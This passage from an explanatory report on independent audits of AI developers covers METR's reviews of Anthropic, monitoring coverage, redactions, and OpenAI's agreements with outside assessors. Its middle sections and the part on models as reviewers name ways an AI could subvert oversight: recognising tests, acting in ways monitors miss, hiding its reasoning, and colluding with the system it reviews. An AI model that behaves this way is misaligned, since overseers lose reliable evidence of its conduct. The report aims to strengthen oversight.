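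Anthropic resolved some issues by explaining them privately, so readers have to take METR's word that the explanations were good. Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure slightly reduced METR's worry about the model's ability to carry out sabotage, but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

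METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a company monitors one session in ten at random, and a model misbehaves in five sessions, the chance of missing all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. A statement that monitoring found no incidents therefore means little unless it includes the share of sessions monitored.

### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

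METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but rejected the argument for that conclusion. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

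The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so the survey would have produced the same result whether everyone thought the probability was 40% or 1%. Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk, to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out.

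Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic wrongly counted the missing response as a no. METR wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to correct the statement. The correction resolved one significant issue but left a larger gap in the argument. Anthropic argued only that the model couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI progress while people still chose the direction.

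METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR was open about relying on this record, so its reasoning was very different from the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". But nobody had that record when Anthropic released the model, so it can't show that the release was justified at the time. Northgate's auditor should state whether G1 appears true now and, separately, whether the evidence Northgate had on the release date was good enough.

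METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports all came out after the models were in public use, so they could improve the next report but couldn't hold back a release. The reviews also happen only if somebody requests them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 report but had not done so, and he recommends that it request one next time.

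### Who controls what the public reads

Anthropic redacted five passages from its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. This kind of outside review is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides the weakest part of an argument.

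METR was able to make a similar statement about its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

A later pilot at OpenAI gave reviewers deeper access but let them publish less. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that never left the building.

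The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system. Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is for the names of Northgate's attack families.

OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The public therefore has independent evidence that an earlier version had weaknesses, but only OpenAI's word that the current version doesn't share them. If this were Northgate's monitor, the registry should record each fix as reported but unverified, and G4 should stay unsupported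 until someone outside the monitoring team had repeated the tests.

| Review | What the company could control | What the reviewers could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2025 | Confidential information in the review | That Anthropic made no changes |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Sensitive information, and whether METR could publish at all | Whether any redactions took place |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | Sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing about redactions on their own authority |
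| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic didn't use its veto in 2026, although METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. An unused veto can still make a reviewer more careful, and METR wants to remove it from future agreements. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

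### Four assessors and a pledge

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

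Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The left-hand column below lists the claims as thezvi quotes them, and the right-hand column gives one way each could look true but be false.

| Claim | How it could mislead |
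|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | A reward encouraged it as a side effect that nobody looked for |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | The monitors missed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model didn't write its reasoning down |

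The first three claims are easier to believe if the fourth is true. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, tests and logs that show no subversion are much weaker evidence that it has never tried. Apollo would do well to spend a large share of its four months on detectability.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand that a finding be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. This is a reasonable compromise, though an employee who knows of a problem that left no written trace may be unable to get it into the report.

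METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work.

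He welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Three safety researchers also see the announcement as a retreat. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration.

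OpenAI replies that it developed the protocols with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only the first phase. It also plans further work with METR and Transluce. Those are fair reasons to start small, but OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee has. OpenAI has not yet met the pledge, though it could in a later phase.

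The difference matters most for problems nobody expected. METR found out about the training pressure at Anthropic by following up an answer that looked satisfactory. An assessor with an agreed scope and a fixed list of contacts can do the same only if the follow-up questions stay within that scope.

### What the law requires

All the reviews so far have depended on the company's consent. Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and California passed a law on AI auditors in 2026. California's earlier Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but doesn't require them to commission an audit.

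Under the AI Act, the European Commission can investigate the provider of a general-purpose model without being invited. It can demand documents from the provider. If these are not enough to determine whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through its interface, or access to its source code. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

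Signatories of the EU Code also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work and METR already appears in most of the examples above.

The value of a compulsory audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily. An auditor can check compliance with an action level of 9.4 hours, but can hardly check whether Anthropic followed its intention to "strongly consider" pausing. A law requiring compliance audits might even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, unless it also specifies what a framework must contain.

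Courts can also obtain evidence, though usually after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but litigation could reveal internal records that no voluntary assessor has seen.

### Language models as reviewers

A thorough audit takes a lot of reading. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers faced with that much text may check its presentation and neglect the argument.

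Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and built prompts from those rules. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) used the prompts to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could detect and describe some flaws, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

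Current models are much stronger than these four, so the ranking is out of date and the weaknesses may be smaller. The study scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but Northgate would also need to know what share of real flaws a model finds. Suppose a safety case has 200 steps, of which 10 are flawed, and a model catches 8 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. A person then has about 18 steps to examine instead of 200. But the 182 steps the model passed still contain two flaws, and a reviewer who trusts the model won't look for them. Northgate could measure how many flaws a model misses by planting known errors in a copy of its safety case, much as it plants misuse attempts to test its monitor.

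Developers already use models to review some of their evidence. Anthropic had one scan its reinforcement learning environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic check of the unscanned environments, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, because one model may miss a whole class of problem or collude with the system under review. It also recommends that people verify the models' judgements. Northgate should also avoid having a model review the safety case for its own release, since the case may assume that the model is honest.
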